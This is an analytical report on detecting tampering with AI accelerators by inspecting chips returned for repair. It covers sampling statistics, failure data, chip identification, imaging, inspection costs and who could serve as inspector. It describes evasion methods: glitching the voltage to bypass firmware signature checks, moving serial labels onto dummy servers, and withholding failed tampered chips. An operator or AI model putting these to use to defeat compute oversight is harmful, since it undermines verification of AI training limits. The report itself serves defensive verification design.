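The chance of finding tampering depends heavily on how often the verifier wants an answer. With 450 chips a year, inspectors would have about 37 to examine each month. If 1% of chips are tampered with, inspectors would have a 31% chance of finding at least one tampered chip in a given month, compared with 99% over the whole year. The chance of catching a run of about 10²⁵ operations within 30 days would be about 75%, which a verifier might well accept, although Shavit aims for 90%.

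The operator's size hardly affects the comparison with Shavit's table. A training run of a given size takes up a smaller share of a larger fleet, so the number of inspections must grow with the fleet, but the number of repairs grows too. The verifier must inspect about 0.77% of the fleet each year to catch a run of about 10²⁵ operations, but only 0.06% to catch one of about 10²⁶. Repairs would supply between 0.45% and 5% of the fleet each year. If these chips are a fair sample, there would be enough to catch the largest training runs, and perhaps somewhat smaller ones.

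### Why failures are uneven even when the operator is honest

Some chips are much more likely to fail than others, and age is one reason. Engineers often describe a machine's failure rate over its life with a "bathtub curve", which starts high, drops to a long flat stretch and rises again as parts wear out. Cui and colleagues saw this early drop on Delta. The system had a serious GPU error every 9 minutes on average during testing, before normal operation began. In normal use, the A100s had one about every 84 minutes. A new data center may therefore send out an early wave of broken chips, but a verifier would learn relatively little from them because the operator would have had hardly any time to tamper with them.

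Early failures may also explain why Delta's H100s needed replacing at a higher rate than its A100s. The H100s had eight failed row remappings in 146 days, and the A100s had none in 895. But each H100 has 96 GB of memory, compared with 40 GB for each A100, and both models can remap at most 512 rows. The Delta team thinks the larger memory is the main reason for the H100s' higher rate of memory errors. Only two H100s were replaced, so it's hard to say how much each factor contributed.

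There is less evidence on whether chips fail more often as they get old. Delta's A100s showed no clear trend over nearly two and a half years of normal use. If older chips do fail more often, inspectors would mostly receive the oldest chips in the fleet, while an operator planning a secret training run would probably prefer to use the newest.

A few machines also cause much of the trouble. Lablup looked at how often staff kept each of 63 servers out of training jobs over 73 days. Three servers accounted for more than half of all exclusions, compared with about 5% if exclusions had been spread evenly. Staff repeatedly excluded two of the three because they had become slow, and a slow server may not produce any error code. A chip in such a server could sit unused for months without meeting the supplier's conditions for a return.

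An earlier paper on Delta, *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025), reports a more extreme case, in which a single GPU produced 99% of the system's 38,905 "uncontained" memory errors. In these errors, the chip fails to confine the damage to the program that was using the faulty memory. One such fault lasted 17 days during testing because no monitoring system prompted staff to reset the GPU. Leaving out the worst GPUs for each type of error raised the average time between errors on a server from 67 hours to 190.

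Repeat repairs reduce the number of different chips that inspectors see. If a chip fails again after the supplier repairs and returns it, inspectors may examine it a second time. That could reveal tampering since the first examination, but it does not count as a second draw in the sampling rule. If half of 5,000 repairs in a year involved chips that inspectors had already examined that year, they would see only 2,500 different chips.

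Failure rates also vary between sites, for reasons that are not obvious. Zhu and colleagues found no strong link between memory errors and temperature, power or how heavily the GPUs were used. The servers with errors changed over time. A verifier would therefore struggle to predict how many failures an honest operator should have, which limits the use of missing failures as a warning sign.

When few chips are replaced, differences in failure rates between sites could greatly affect the chance of finding a tampered chip. The rate of double-bit errors on Polaris was about eight times the rate on Perlmutter, a supercomputer at the National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center. Suppose the invented operator has two halls of 50,000 chips each, and chips in one hall need replacing eight times as often as those in the other. Suppose all 1,000 tampered chips are in the more reliable hall,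 where they make up 2% of the chips. If 450 chips were replaced over the year, only 50 would come from that hall. If tampered chips fail as often as their neighbours, the chance of finding at least one would be about 64%, compared with 99% for a random sample of 450 from both halls. If 5,000 chips were replaced, about 556 would come from the more reliable hall, and inspectors would almost certainly find a tampered one.

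## What can a failed chip still prove?

A large supply of failed chips only helps if inspectors can tell which ones have been tampered with. They would first have to confirm that they have the right chip, because a clean result on the wrong one is useless. Then they would read its logs and look for signs of tampering.

What inspectors can learn from a failed chip depends on how it failed. A GPU that has run out of spare memory rows may still start up, report which firmware it is running and sign that report with its secret key. A GPU that won't start can do none of this. Of the six GPUs that staff replaced on Delta, four would not start. Six GPUs are too few to estimate a general rate, but inspectors should expect to receive some that won't start.

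| Evidence | Chip that still starts | Chip that won't start |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number on the label | Readable | Readable |
| Signed proof of identity | Available | Probably lost |
| Usage logs | Available | Readable only if they are in separate memory that still works |
| Firmware | The chip can report it | Readable if it is in a separate memory chip that still works |
| Packaging, solder and circuit board | Visible | Visible |
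| Circuits in the silicon | Visible in detail only if inspectors destroy the chip | The same, but the chip may be worthless anyway |

### Is it the right chip?

The serial number is the obvious thing to check first, but stickers are easy to move. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a press release from March 2026, describes the alleged smuggling scheme that Avellar and Grunewald discuss. According to the indictment, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, claiming it would use them itself, and large numbers of them went on to China. The defendants allegedly hid this by setting up thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working replicas, where the company was supposed to be storing the real ones.

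The dummies allegedly stood in a rented warehouse for an August 2025 audit by the manufacturer, which *Supermicro's cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs* (Gerut, 2026) identifies as Super Micro. Some were allegedly used again for a US Commerce Department inspection. Beforehand, one defendant and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and attach them to the dummies and their boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded the two doing this.

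One of the three defendants, former Super Micro contractor Ting-Wei Sun, later pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The court will sentence Sun in September 2027, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). As of October, Super Micro's co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw had pleaded not guilty and the third defendant had not appeared in court. The company is not a defendant.

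PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026) reports that the Justice Department unsealed an indictment on 8 December alleging that a Chinese electronics executive working on behalf of the company Megaspeed conspired to divert servers with NVIDIA chips to China. International Business Times' *Nvidia's Huang Said 'Diversion Is Not Acceptable.'* (2026) describes the indictment as an expansion of the Super Micro case.

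The alleged trick would be even easier with broken chips. An inspector could expose a dummy server by switching it on, but nobody expects a chip that has been reported dead to work. An operator could keep a tampered chip, put its serial number on an untampered chip that really has failed, and send that in instead. To catch this, inspectors would need to check more than the serial number. For example, if the manufacturer recorded which circuit board and memory stacks it combined with each processor, inspectors could check the parts against that record.

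Remote attestation could identify a working chip, but someone with physical access may be able to extract the secret key that attestation relies on. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* therefore proposes identifying each GPU by its "fingerprint", the measurable ways its hardware differs from that of other GPUs. In small-scale tests, the proof of concept recognised previously measured GPUs with up to 100% accuracy.

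Small tests are a weak guide to how well this would work on a large fleet, because an operator that wanted to substitute one chip for another could search its whole stock for the closest match. Suppose two different chips had a one-in-a-million chance of matching. The hypothetical operator has 100,000 chips, so there would be about a 10% chance that at least one other chip could pass for the one the inspectors wanted.

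Taking a GPU's fingerprint probably requires running it, so a dead GPU would have no usable fingerprint. A damaged one might give different readings from those the verifier recorded when the chip was healthy. For dead chips, the verifier would need a way to identify them without turning them on, such as close-up photographs of each chip's package taken at delivery.

### What do its logs show?

In Shavit's scheme, the inspectors and the operator together rerun parts of the training to check that the operator's records would have produced each logged snapshot. This check doesn't require the original chip, so once the inspectors have the hashes, it no longer matters that the chip is broken.

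Getting the hashes off a dead chip is harder. The chip's high-bandwidth memory will have lost its contents. If the hashes are in permanent memory inside the processor, inspectors may be unable to read them once the processor has failed. If they are in a separate memory chip on the board, a laboratory could remove that chip and read it directly. A designer who wanted inspectors to be able to use failed accelerators would choose separate storage and have the processor sign each entry as it wrote it, so that nobody could change the log later without leaving evidence.

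A chip that fails early in a forbidden training run will also hold less evidence of it. If a chip logs a snapshot every ten days on average, the chance that it has logged at least one is 63% after ten days of work and 95% after 30.

Another approach is to keep the logs outside the accelerator. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe FlexHEG, a system in which a separate "guarantee processor" monitors the accelerator from inside a protective enclosure. They want this processor to have enough permanent memory for months of logs, and they think the most promising place for it is the network interface controller, which connects the accelerator to the rest of the cluster. Logs stored there could survive if the GPU failed, but an inspector who received only the GPU wouldn't get them.

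Petrie and Aarne also suggest that each accelerator could frequently send an "all OK" signal, so that someone can investigate any that stop. For repair-based inspection, these signals would give the verifier its own record of when a chip last worked. If a chip's signals stopped six weeks before the operator reported a fault, inspectors could ask what happened in between.

### When a dead chip is itself a warning

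Petrie and Aarne describe several ways an enclosure could permanently disable an AI chip after detecting tampering. Capacitors could send a damaging voltage surge through the chip. Thousands or millions of tiny one-time switches, called antifuses, could close and leave the chip unable to run. A more experimental option is to ignite a small amount of nanothermite, a material that burns extremely hot, on the chip's surface.

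With safeguards like these, some of an operator's dead chips might come from failed attempts at tampering, and the operator could conveniently get rid of them by sending them in for repair. Inspectors would have a good chance of recognising such a chip, because closed antifuses or burn marks look different from ordinary memory failure. They would still need to rule out a false trigger. Petrie and Aarne want false triggers to be rare, but even rare ones would sometimes occur among 100,000 chips.

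An operator might also destroy a chip on purpose to hide what it had done, so inspectors should compare the damage with the reported fault. For example, a burnt processor would not match the reported fault on a GPU returned for failed memory remapping.

### Has anyone altered it?

Physical evidence survives a chip's failure best. A dead chip still has its packaging, solder joints and circuit board, and inspectors can photograph all of them. They can also check solder joints hidden under a component with the kind of X-ray machine that electronics factories use for this. If the chip has a protective enclosure with a fine conductive mesh in its walls, as in some designs that Petrie and Aarne describe, inspectors could probably test the mesh for breaks with their own equipment.

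The circuits inside the silicon are much harder to see. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) reviews the ways to image them. X-ray and infrared methods can leave the chip intact, but so far they either need a synchrotron (a type of particle accelerator) or can't show enough detail. The more practical method is to grind or etch away part of the chip and photograph it with an electron microscope, which destroys the chip.

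Inspectors can do whatever they like with a chip that nobody intends to repair, including cutting it open. They can't cut open a healthy accelerator they have borrowed, because they have to return it in working order.

### How well do chip images reveal changes?

The best evidence comes from an experiment that Puschner, Moos and colleagues presented in 2023 in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*. One team, playing the attacker, made ten small changes to each of four chip designs. The chips came from four generations of manufacturing technology, from 90 nanometres down to 28 (smaller numbers mean finer circuits). A second team received electron-microscope images of the finished chips and design files that did not exactly match them, and had to find every difference.

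Chip designers build circuits from thousands or millions of standard "cells", small blocks that each do a simple job such as combining two signals, and fill the gaps with blank filler cells. The second team's software lined up the images with the design, then looked for working cells where the design had only filler. It also compared each working cell with a reference image of the same type to check whether someone had replaced it with another kind.

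| Chip | Cells | Area imaged | Changes found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 2.1 mm² | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 1.8 mm² | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 1.1 mm² | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 1.0 mm² | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours |

Overall, the team found 37 of the 40 changes among 3.4 million cells, with 517 false alarms. All three misses and most of the false alarms were on the 28-nanometre chip. Debris or dust on the samples affected 161 cells.

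*Detecting manipulations in microchips*, Ruhr University Bochum's press release about the experiment, quotes a suggestion that machine learning could probably catch the changes the team missed. But Dorschel and colleagues reanalysed the same images and found that better software has limits. They averaged 50 images of each type of cell and measured how closely the types resembled each other. In the 28-nanometre chip, five pairs of cells with different functions had identical patterns of visible connections. The 90- and 40-nanometre chips had one such pair each.

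Many of the most similar pairs do opposite jobs. In one pair, for example, one cell passes a signal on unchanged and the other reverses it. Dorschel and colleagues designed, but did not manufacture, a small processor in which swapping two cells made the check on a program's privileges always succeed, so any program could do things reserved for the most trusted software. They also improved detection of the original 40 changes, finding all of them, and they note that more sensitive imaging might distinguish some of the matching pairs. Electrical tests might also catch such a swap, but inspectors can't run them on a dead chip.

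Both papers deal with a different threat from the one considered here, in which someone alters the design before or during manufacture. An operator that buys a finished chip can't swap its cells. It could cut or add connections, but Petrie and Aarne think that tampering with logic on a well-protected chip would probably require an advanced tool such as a focused ion beam, which can remove or deposit material on a microscopic scale. The photographs in the 2023 experiment showed the bottom layer of the chip, where the cells are, so they might not reveal a change to the wiring above. The experiment also began by grinding silicon off the back, which could remove the evidence if an attacker had drilled in from that side, so inspectors would need to photograph that surface first.

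The size of an H100's processor, about 814 square millimetres, is a further obstacle. At the speed the team achieved on its 28-nanometre chip, photographing the whole processor would take one microscope about three and a half years and produce around 300,000 false alarms. The H100's circuits are also much finer than 28 nanometres, so they would need more detailed images.

Inspectors could avoid most of that work by photographing only the parts of the chip that matter for the safeguard. Petrie and Aarne propose publishing the design of the guarantee processor, which is much smaller than the accelerator, so that outsiders can compare it with scans of randomly selected chips. The chipmaker would not have to reveal the rest of its design.

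Inspectors are probably more likely to find an operator's alterations in the packaging and boards than in the silicon. Someone who wanted to tamper with 1,000 accelerators would find it far easier to rework their boards than to edit each processor with an ion beam. However, no one appears to have published a test of how often inspectors would recognise a reworked accelerator board.

### Telling repair from tampering

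Ordinary repairs leave some of the same marks as tampering. Removing a heat sink disturbs the material between it and the chip. A workshop that replaces a failed voltage regulator leaves fresh solder on the board, and so does an attacker who attaches a wire beside it. Any chip in the repair flow may have been repaired several times. If the supplier refurbished it and sent it to a new customer, some of the marks may predate the current operator.

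To know what the chip should look like, inspectors would need photographs and X-ray images of intact boards of the same model, preferably from the same production batch, because manufacturers sometimes change components between batches. They would also need a record of each repair, with the date, the parts replaced, the technician's name and photographs of the result, so that they could spot any solder joint the record doesn't account for.

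An operator's own repair log is weak evidence because the operator could falsify it. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants prepared false documents as well as dummy servers. A log kept by the supplier or an outside technician is better evidence.

Petrie and Aarne warn that an operator could use maintenance to disguise tampering. They suggest reducing the need for maintenance and creating "structured access protocols" for the maintenance that remains, but they don't say what these protocols should contain. A plausible version would have someone from outside the operator watch as the technician opens the enclosure, record what the technician does and fit a new seal afterwards.

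Petrie and Aarne's main idea for reducing maintenance is to put spare accelerators inside the sealed enclosure, so that the system keeps working after a few fail. Solid-state drives already use spare memory in this way. The number of spares needed depends heavily on the failure rate. A rack of 72 GPUs would lose between one and two over five years at Delta's replacement rate, but about 18 if 5% failed each year. They expect spares to work better in NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks, where the GPUs communicate through central switches, than in Google's TPU clusters, where each chip connects to its neighbours and one failure can disrupt the network.

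Sealed spares would make tampering harder to disguise, but they would also cut off the supply of failed chips. If nobody opened a rack for five years, inspectors would receive nothing from it until then, and would then get all 72 GPUs at once. A verifier probably can't have both a tightly sealed system and a steady flow of repairs to inspect. Petrie and Aarne say more research is needed on how often accelerators undergo maintenance and how far operators could reduce that frequency.

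### Firmware changes that leave no mark

An operator that changes only the firmware may leave no physical evidence to photograph. Requiring signed firmware is meant to prevent such changes, but Petrie and Aarne describe a common way around the signature check. The attacker replaces the firmware, then disturbs the chip's voltage just as it verifies the signature. A chip without protection against this can wrongly accept the replacement firmware.

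This attack may leave physical evidence. The chip checks the signature each time it starts, so the operator would probably have to repeat the attack after every restart. Doing that on 1,000 chips would be much easier with a small device permanently attached to each board, which an inspector could see. If the operator removed the device before sending the chip away, solder or scratches might remain. But if the operator found a software flaw that could be exploited without touching the board, the attack might leave no mark.

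Inspectors can still examine a failed chip's firmware. Accelerators commonly keep at least some of it in a separate memory chip on the board, which a laboratory may be able to read even when the processor is dead. The laboratory could then compare the contents with the manufacturer's official version. However, the operator could restore the original firmware before shipping the chip.

A sudden failure makes this a little harder. If the GPU no longer starts, the operator can't use the normal update program and has to write to the memory chip directly. This takes the right equipment and more effort, and someone in a hurry may forget or make a mistake. The best time to read a dead chip's firmware is still before the operator has a chance to work on it.

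### What misses and false alarms do to the sample

Inspectors will miss some tampered chips, for example because the operator restored the original firmware. If they recognise 80% of the tampered chips they examine, and we assume for now that the inspected chips are a fair sample of the fleet, the share of chips they can identify as tampered falls from 1% to 0.8%. The verifier then needs to inspect 373 chips for a 95% chance of detecting tampering, a modest increase from 299.

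False alarms can be a much bigger problem. Suppose inspectors also wrongly flag 2% of clean chips, perhaps because of unrecorded repairs. Among 373 chips, they would expect to flag about three tampered ones and seven clean ones. They would still expect to flag seven or eight if the operator were honest, so one alarm, or even several, would be very weak evidence of tampering.

If the verifier had no way to check the alarms, it would have to look for an unusually high number of them. An honest operator would have 2% of its chips flagged and the tampering operator about 2.8%. To tell these apart with a 5% chance of accusing an honest operator and a 5% chance of missing a dishonest one, inspectors would have to examine roughly 4,100 chips, eleven times as many as before. That is most of the 5,000 repairs a year in the favourable estimate and far more than the 450 in the cautious one.

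A second, more thorough examination avoids most of that extra work. If it reliably separates tampered chips from clean ones, inspectors can stay with 373 chips and re-examine only the ten or so they flagged. The second examination can include cutting open chips that were already going to be scrapped.

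## How much disruption would be saved, and who would do the inspecting?

Inspecting a failed accelerator adds very little to the operator's work, because someone has to remove it anyway. Inspecting a working one is more disruptive, though less so if a technician already has its server open for another repair.

| Cost | Chip already removed as faulty | Working chip, server already open for repair | Working chip, separate visit |
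|---|---|---|---|
| Job interruption | None added | A slightly longer repair | The operator must empty the server and move or restart its work |
| Technician time | Packing and paperwork | One extra removal and refit | Opening the server, removal, refit and a full retest |
| Spare parts | None beyond the normal replacement | An extra chip and fresh thermal material | The same |
| Risk of damage | Matters only if the supplier hopes to repair the chip | A healthy chip and its connectors | The same, in a server that had no fault |
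| Exposure of secrets | Low if the chip leaves the building | Higher if inspectors enter the data hall | The same |

### What it costs to take a working chip

*SIGMA* estimates that a failure wastes more than 12,000 accelerator-hours if a job on 2,048 accelerators takes six hours to recover. A planned removal wastes less, because the operator can first save the job's progress and move it to another server. By July 2025, Microsoft's cluster needed less than 10 minutes on average to restart a job, down from 2.5 hours in March. Testing a server before it went back into use still took about four and a half hours.

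Suppose the hypothetical operator gives up 299 working chips a year for inspection, enough for a 95% chance of catching tampering that affects 1% of its fleet. Each removal takes an eight-GPU server out of use for eight hours and stops a 2,048-GPU job for 10 minutes. The operator would lose about 121,000 GPU-hours a year, or 0.014% of what its 100,000 GPUs could deliver. If every restart took 2.5 hours rather than 10 minutes, the loss would still be under 0.2%. Avellar and Grunewald therefore seem right that a few extra removals would cause little disruption, and inspecting failed chips instead would save little computing time.

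The inspections would also require only a modest amount of labour. Taking a GPU out of some H100 servers requires two people. If each removal takes them four hours, 299 removals would take about 2,400 person-hours, somewhat more than one technician's working year. The work is delicate. Lenovo's *Install the B200 GPU complex* lists a torque screwdriver, special service kits and fresh thermal pads, and recommends keeping the reusable kits at the data center. Dell instructs technicians to remove at least ten heat sinks and loosen 16 screws before lifting out an A100 board. Newer racks may be easier to work on. NVIDIA describes the compute trays in its third-generation MGX design as free of cables, hoses and fans.

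No one appears to have published how often technicians damage a healthy accelerator while removing it. Even if one removal in 100 ruined a chip, the operator would lose three chips a year this way, compared with the hundreds or thousands that fail on their own.

A shortage of spares could cause more disruption than removing the chips. If shipping and inspection take 10 days, about eight of the 299 chips will be away at any time. Without a spare to replace a missing chip, a whole eight-GPU server might stand idle for those 10 days. But eight spares is a small number for a fleet of this size. Users of Microsoft's cluster held back 3.37% of its capacity as a backup, and the same share would be 3,370 chips for the invented operator.

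If the chip is returned after inspection, the technician has to open the server a second time, and the operator may not want the chip back because a foreign inspector could have altered it. The verifier could avoid this by permanently exchanging each chip for a new one from the manufacturer, but that would take 299 new accelerators a year. When a chip fails and the supplier sends an advance replacement, the failed chip usually doesn't go back to the same operator, so inspecting it avoids these problems. This may be a bigger practical advantage than the computing time saved.

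Taking a working chip during another repair avoids a separate shutdown, but it doesn't remove the concern about whether the chip will be returned. This approach is least disruptive where technicians replace whole boards or trays, because they already remove working chips along with the failed one.

### Where inspection would still cause delay

An inspector who wants to watch the removal has only a few hours to reach the data center. Under its fastest on-site service, NVIDIA aims to have an engineer there within four hours of the end of diagnostic testing. It offers this only in certain regions, and setting up on-site service somewhere new can take up to eight weeks. Inspectors would need similar coverage or a permanent post at each large data center. Otherwise the server would sit idle until an inspector arrived.

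An inspector who can examine the chip after its removal has more time. NVIDIA's 10-day limit for shipping the old part would allow weekly visits to the loading dock. If a treaty required 14 days' notice before a chip left the site, the notice period alone would exceed NVIDIA's deadline, and the supplier would have to agree to an exception.

With advance replacement, a delay at this stage affects the supplier more than the operator. The supplier may want to repair the old chip and use it as someone else's replacement, but can't while the chip waits for an inspector. If inspectors held each of the invented operator's 5,000 returns a year for 10 days, about 137 chips would be waiting at any time. A 30-day hold would raise that to about 411. With only 450 returns a year, about 12 chips would be waiting with a 10-day hold and about 37 with a 30-day hold.

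The delay would still affect some operators. An operator without advance replacement has to wait for its own chip to come back, and one that repairs chips in-house may need the repaired chips to restock its storeroom. In Microsoft's cluster, outside servicing schedules were already the main limit on how quickly failed servers could be repaired, so an inspection hold would lengthen an existing wait.

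### What data could a returned part still hold?

A failed GPU on its own probably holds little of the operator's data, because its high-bandwidth memory loses its contents when the power goes off. The usage logs in Shavit's design would add little. Each chip copies the part of the neural network in its own memory to storage that the operator controls, and keeps only a hash of that copy, which reveals practically nothing about the model.

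Whole servers and trays can hold more data. Dell lists the parts of one GPU server, the PowerEdge XE8545, that keep data without power, including a 32 MB flash chip for the startup firmware and 8 GB of storage for the management controller. That is plenty of room for event logs, which could show when the server was running and what went wrong with it. The list doesn't cover optional parts that aren't soldered to the motherboard, so an operator might need a separate list for the GPUs.

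A verifier could borrow the format of Supermicro's *Statement of Volatility (SOV)*, which lists whether each component keeps data without power, whether it holds user data and how to erase it. An inspection agreement would need another column, because erasing a part can destroy evidence. If an operator wipes a firmware chip before shipping it, as an ordinary security precaution, inspectors can no longer compare its firmware with the official version.

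The two sides would therefore have to agree in advance which parts the operator may remove, which it may erase and which no one may touch. Inspectors could copy the firmware at the data center, with the operator's staff watching, before anyone erased anything. If the operator keeps the whole part under a media retention contract, inspectors would have to do the rest of their work at the data center too.

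The chipmaker also has secrets to protect. Inspectors who cut open a chip can study its design, so a US chipmaker would probably object to a Chinese laboratory inspecting its chips.

### How many inspectors?

Shavit assumes that one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year, especially if operators bring the chips to a central place. No one seems to have tested this assumption. At 1,000 chips a year, an inspector working 230 eight-hour days would have a little under two hours per chip. That may be enough to check the serial number, read the logs and photograph the board, but a more thorough examination could easily take a day.

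| Chips to examine | Chips a year | Inspectors at 1,000 chips a year each | Inspectors at one chip a day each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough to catch 1% tampering, checked once a year | 299 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| All repairs, cautious estimate | 450 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Enough to catch 1% tampering, checked every month | 3,588 | 3.6 | 16 |
| All repairs, favourable estimate | 5,000 | 5 | 22 |

Suspicious chips would need extra time. If inspectors wrongly flag 2% of 5,000 clean chips, they would have about 100 false alarms to investigate. If each takes a specialist a week, that work would occupy roughly two more people for a year.

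Keeping inspectors on hand for repairs could take more staff than examining the chips. Repairs happen at all hours, and keeping one inspector at one gate around the clock takes about five people. Under Shavit's assumption, the same number could examine all 5,000 chips. A separate visit is easier to staff because inspectors can examine 25 chips in a day or two and then leave.

Shavit also estimates how many inspectors the whole world would need. To catch a training run of about 10²⁵ operations among 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, had 280 in 2021.

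### The chipmaker as inspector

The chipmaker is the most convenient inspector. It already receives many of the failed parts, and it has the design files, intact boards for comparison and laboratories that can open a chip. But it would be inspecting its own customers. If it reported that a customer had tampered with chips, it could lose a large buyer and would reveal that its safeguard had failed.

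The debate over the Chip Security Act suggests that it can be hard to get a candid answer from the industry. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, gave to MIT Technology Review. According to Foster, NVIDIA representatives said privately that the company could implement the bill's tracking measures. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, had publicly called the measures "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster is the only source for the private statement; NVIDIA's representatives put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond to requests for comment.

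NVIDIA's nationality is a further problem. Chinese regulators summoned the company on 31 July 2025 to explain "backdoor safety risks" in its H20 chips (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*). The regulators were concerned that someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*. NVIDIA denied that its chips have backdoors. Whether or not the concern was sincere, a government that raises it is unlikely to accept NVIDIA as a neutral inspector.

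NVIDIA also wouldn't see many of the chips that most interest a US verifier. The company cannot legally repair or replace restricted products in China, according to BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025).

### Server makers and repair contractors

About a dozen small Chinese companies do those repairs instead. One told reporters that it fixes up to 500 NVIDIA AI chips a month, for 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) each. At that rate, it could handle all 5,000 of the hypothetical operator's failures in a year. BNN Bloomberg reports that such companies generally diagnose faults in circuit boards and GPU memory and replace broken parts. Their technicians should therefore be good at noticing an unexpected wire or fresh solder. However, they would be equally good at tampering with the chips themselves, and they depend on operators for their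 income.

Server makers have trained technicians and know their own circuit boards, but they also sell to the operators. In the Super Micro case, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* that Liaw, the co-founder who has pleaded not guilty, conspired to deceive the company's compliance team while he sat on the company's board. Whatever the verdict, a verifier would have to consider that a server maker's staff might mislead its own inspectors.

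### Independent laboratories and public inspectors

US export rules already give an independent laboratory a similar role. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lets the bureau approve exports of chips such as NVIDIA's H200 to China case by case, if a laboratory tests every shipment first. The laboratory can test a representative sample that it chooses. It must have no financial stake in anyone involved in the sale and may gain nothing from the export except its testing fee. The bureau can withdraw a laboratory's approval at any time.

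These tests confirm a chip's performance, such as its processing power and memory bandwidth. Looking for tampering would take different skills, and the laboratory would still need design files and reference images from the chipmaker.

A laboratory can be independent of the seller without being neutral between countries. The US rule, for example, requires the laboratory to have its headquarters and do its testing in the United States, and no company based in China may control it. China could just as reasonably insist on a Chinese laboratory.

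Government inspectors suit domestic regulation because they have legal powers that companies lack, but foreign operators may suspect them of spying. An international body could employ people from both sides and examine chips at a neutral site, but it would have to build or hire laboratories and persuade chipmakers to share their designs. Baker and colleagues suggest that rival states jointly vet the devices that monitor AI chips. The states could also jointly vet an inspector's X-ray machines and memory readers, so that neither side could secretly use them to copy data or hide a result.

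| Inspector | What it already has | What a rival state would probably want |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker | Many returned parts, design files and laboratories | Its own observers, and the right to re-examine any chip that the company clears |
| Server maker or repair contractor | Technicians and knowledge of the boards | Payment that doesn't depend on the operator, and unannounced checks of its work |
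| Independent laboratory | No financial stake in the sale | Owners and a location acceptable to both sides, or a second laboratory of its own choice |
| Government agency | Legal powers | The same access to the other side's chips |
| International body | Possibly, staff from both sides | Jointly vetted equipment and limits on what inspectors may copy |

Splitting the work is probably easier than finding one inspector that everyone trusts. The supplier could store the returned parts and provide reference images, while a joint team from both countries examined the chips. The team could send any chip it disagreed about to a laboratory that both countries had approved. Each country could also test the team by occasionally slipping in a chip with a known alteration.

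## What happens to detection when the operator decides which chips are faulty?

Inspectors can find a tampered chip in the repair flow only if the operator sends one in. If the hypothetical operator reported every failure, about one in 100 returned chips would be tampered, and 300 inspections a year would probably find at least one. But the operator knows which chips it has altered and can leave their failures unreported.

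### How much the operator gains by withholding

The reporting share, h, is the fraction of failed tampered chips that the operator lets into the repair flow. At h = 1 it reports them all, and at h = 0 it reports none. Suppose that 5% of the operator's 100,000 chips fail each year, and that tampered and clean chips fail equally often. The year's failures are then:

- 99,000 × 5% = 4,950 clean chips, all of which the operator reports
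- 1,000 × 5% = 50 tampered chips, of which it reports 50h

The tampered share of the returns is therefore 50h / (4,950 + 50h). In general, with p as the tampered share of the whole fleet, it is

q = ph / (1 − p + ph)

The fleet size and failure rate cancel out. If inspectors choose n of the returned chips at random, their chance of finding at least one tampered chip is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, the same rule as before with q in place of p.

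If inspectors examine every returned chip, they miss the tampering only if none of the 50 failed tampered chips is returned. If each has the same independent chance h of being returned, the chance of detection is 1 − (1 − h)⁵⁰.

| Reporting share (h) | Tampered share of returns (q) | Chance of detection, 300 returns inspected | Chance of detection, all returns inspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 95% | Almost 100% |
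| 0.5 | 0.5% | 78% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 26% | 99% |
| 0.01 | 0.01% | 3% | 39% |
| 0.001 | 0.001% | 0.3% | 5% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An operator that holds back nine out of ten failed tampered chips cuts the chance of detection from 95% to 26%. Inspectors would have to examine nearly 3,000 returns instead of 300 to get back to 95%.

Inspecting every returned chip makes it much harder for the operator to avoid detection. To keep its risk of detection below 5% a year, it would have to withhold all but about one in 1,000 of the tampered chips that fail. About 250 tampered chips would fail over five years, and to keep the total risk below 5% over that period, the operator could let through only about one in 4,900.

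The operator can hide tampering more easily if few chips fail. At the cautious estimate of 450 replacements a year, only four or five tampered chips would fail. The operator could then let about one in 88 of them be returned and still keep its yearly risk of being caught below 5%, even if inspectors examined every return.

### What the model assumes

The model assumes that inspectors recognise every tampered chip they examine. If they recognise only 80%, an operator facing full inspection can let through about one chip in 780 instead of one in 1,000. Restoring a tampered chip to its original state before shipping it has the same effect as withholding it, if the restoration leaves no trace.

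Tampered chips may also fail more or less often than clean ones. If they fail k times as often, the formula becomes q = pkh / (1 − p + pkh), so k and h affect q only through their product. If tampering doubles the failure rate, an operator that withholds half of its failed tampered chips only offsets that increase. But an operator that runs its tampered chips gently, or uses them only for occasional secret work, could reduce k below 1 and lower its risk of detection without withholding any chips.

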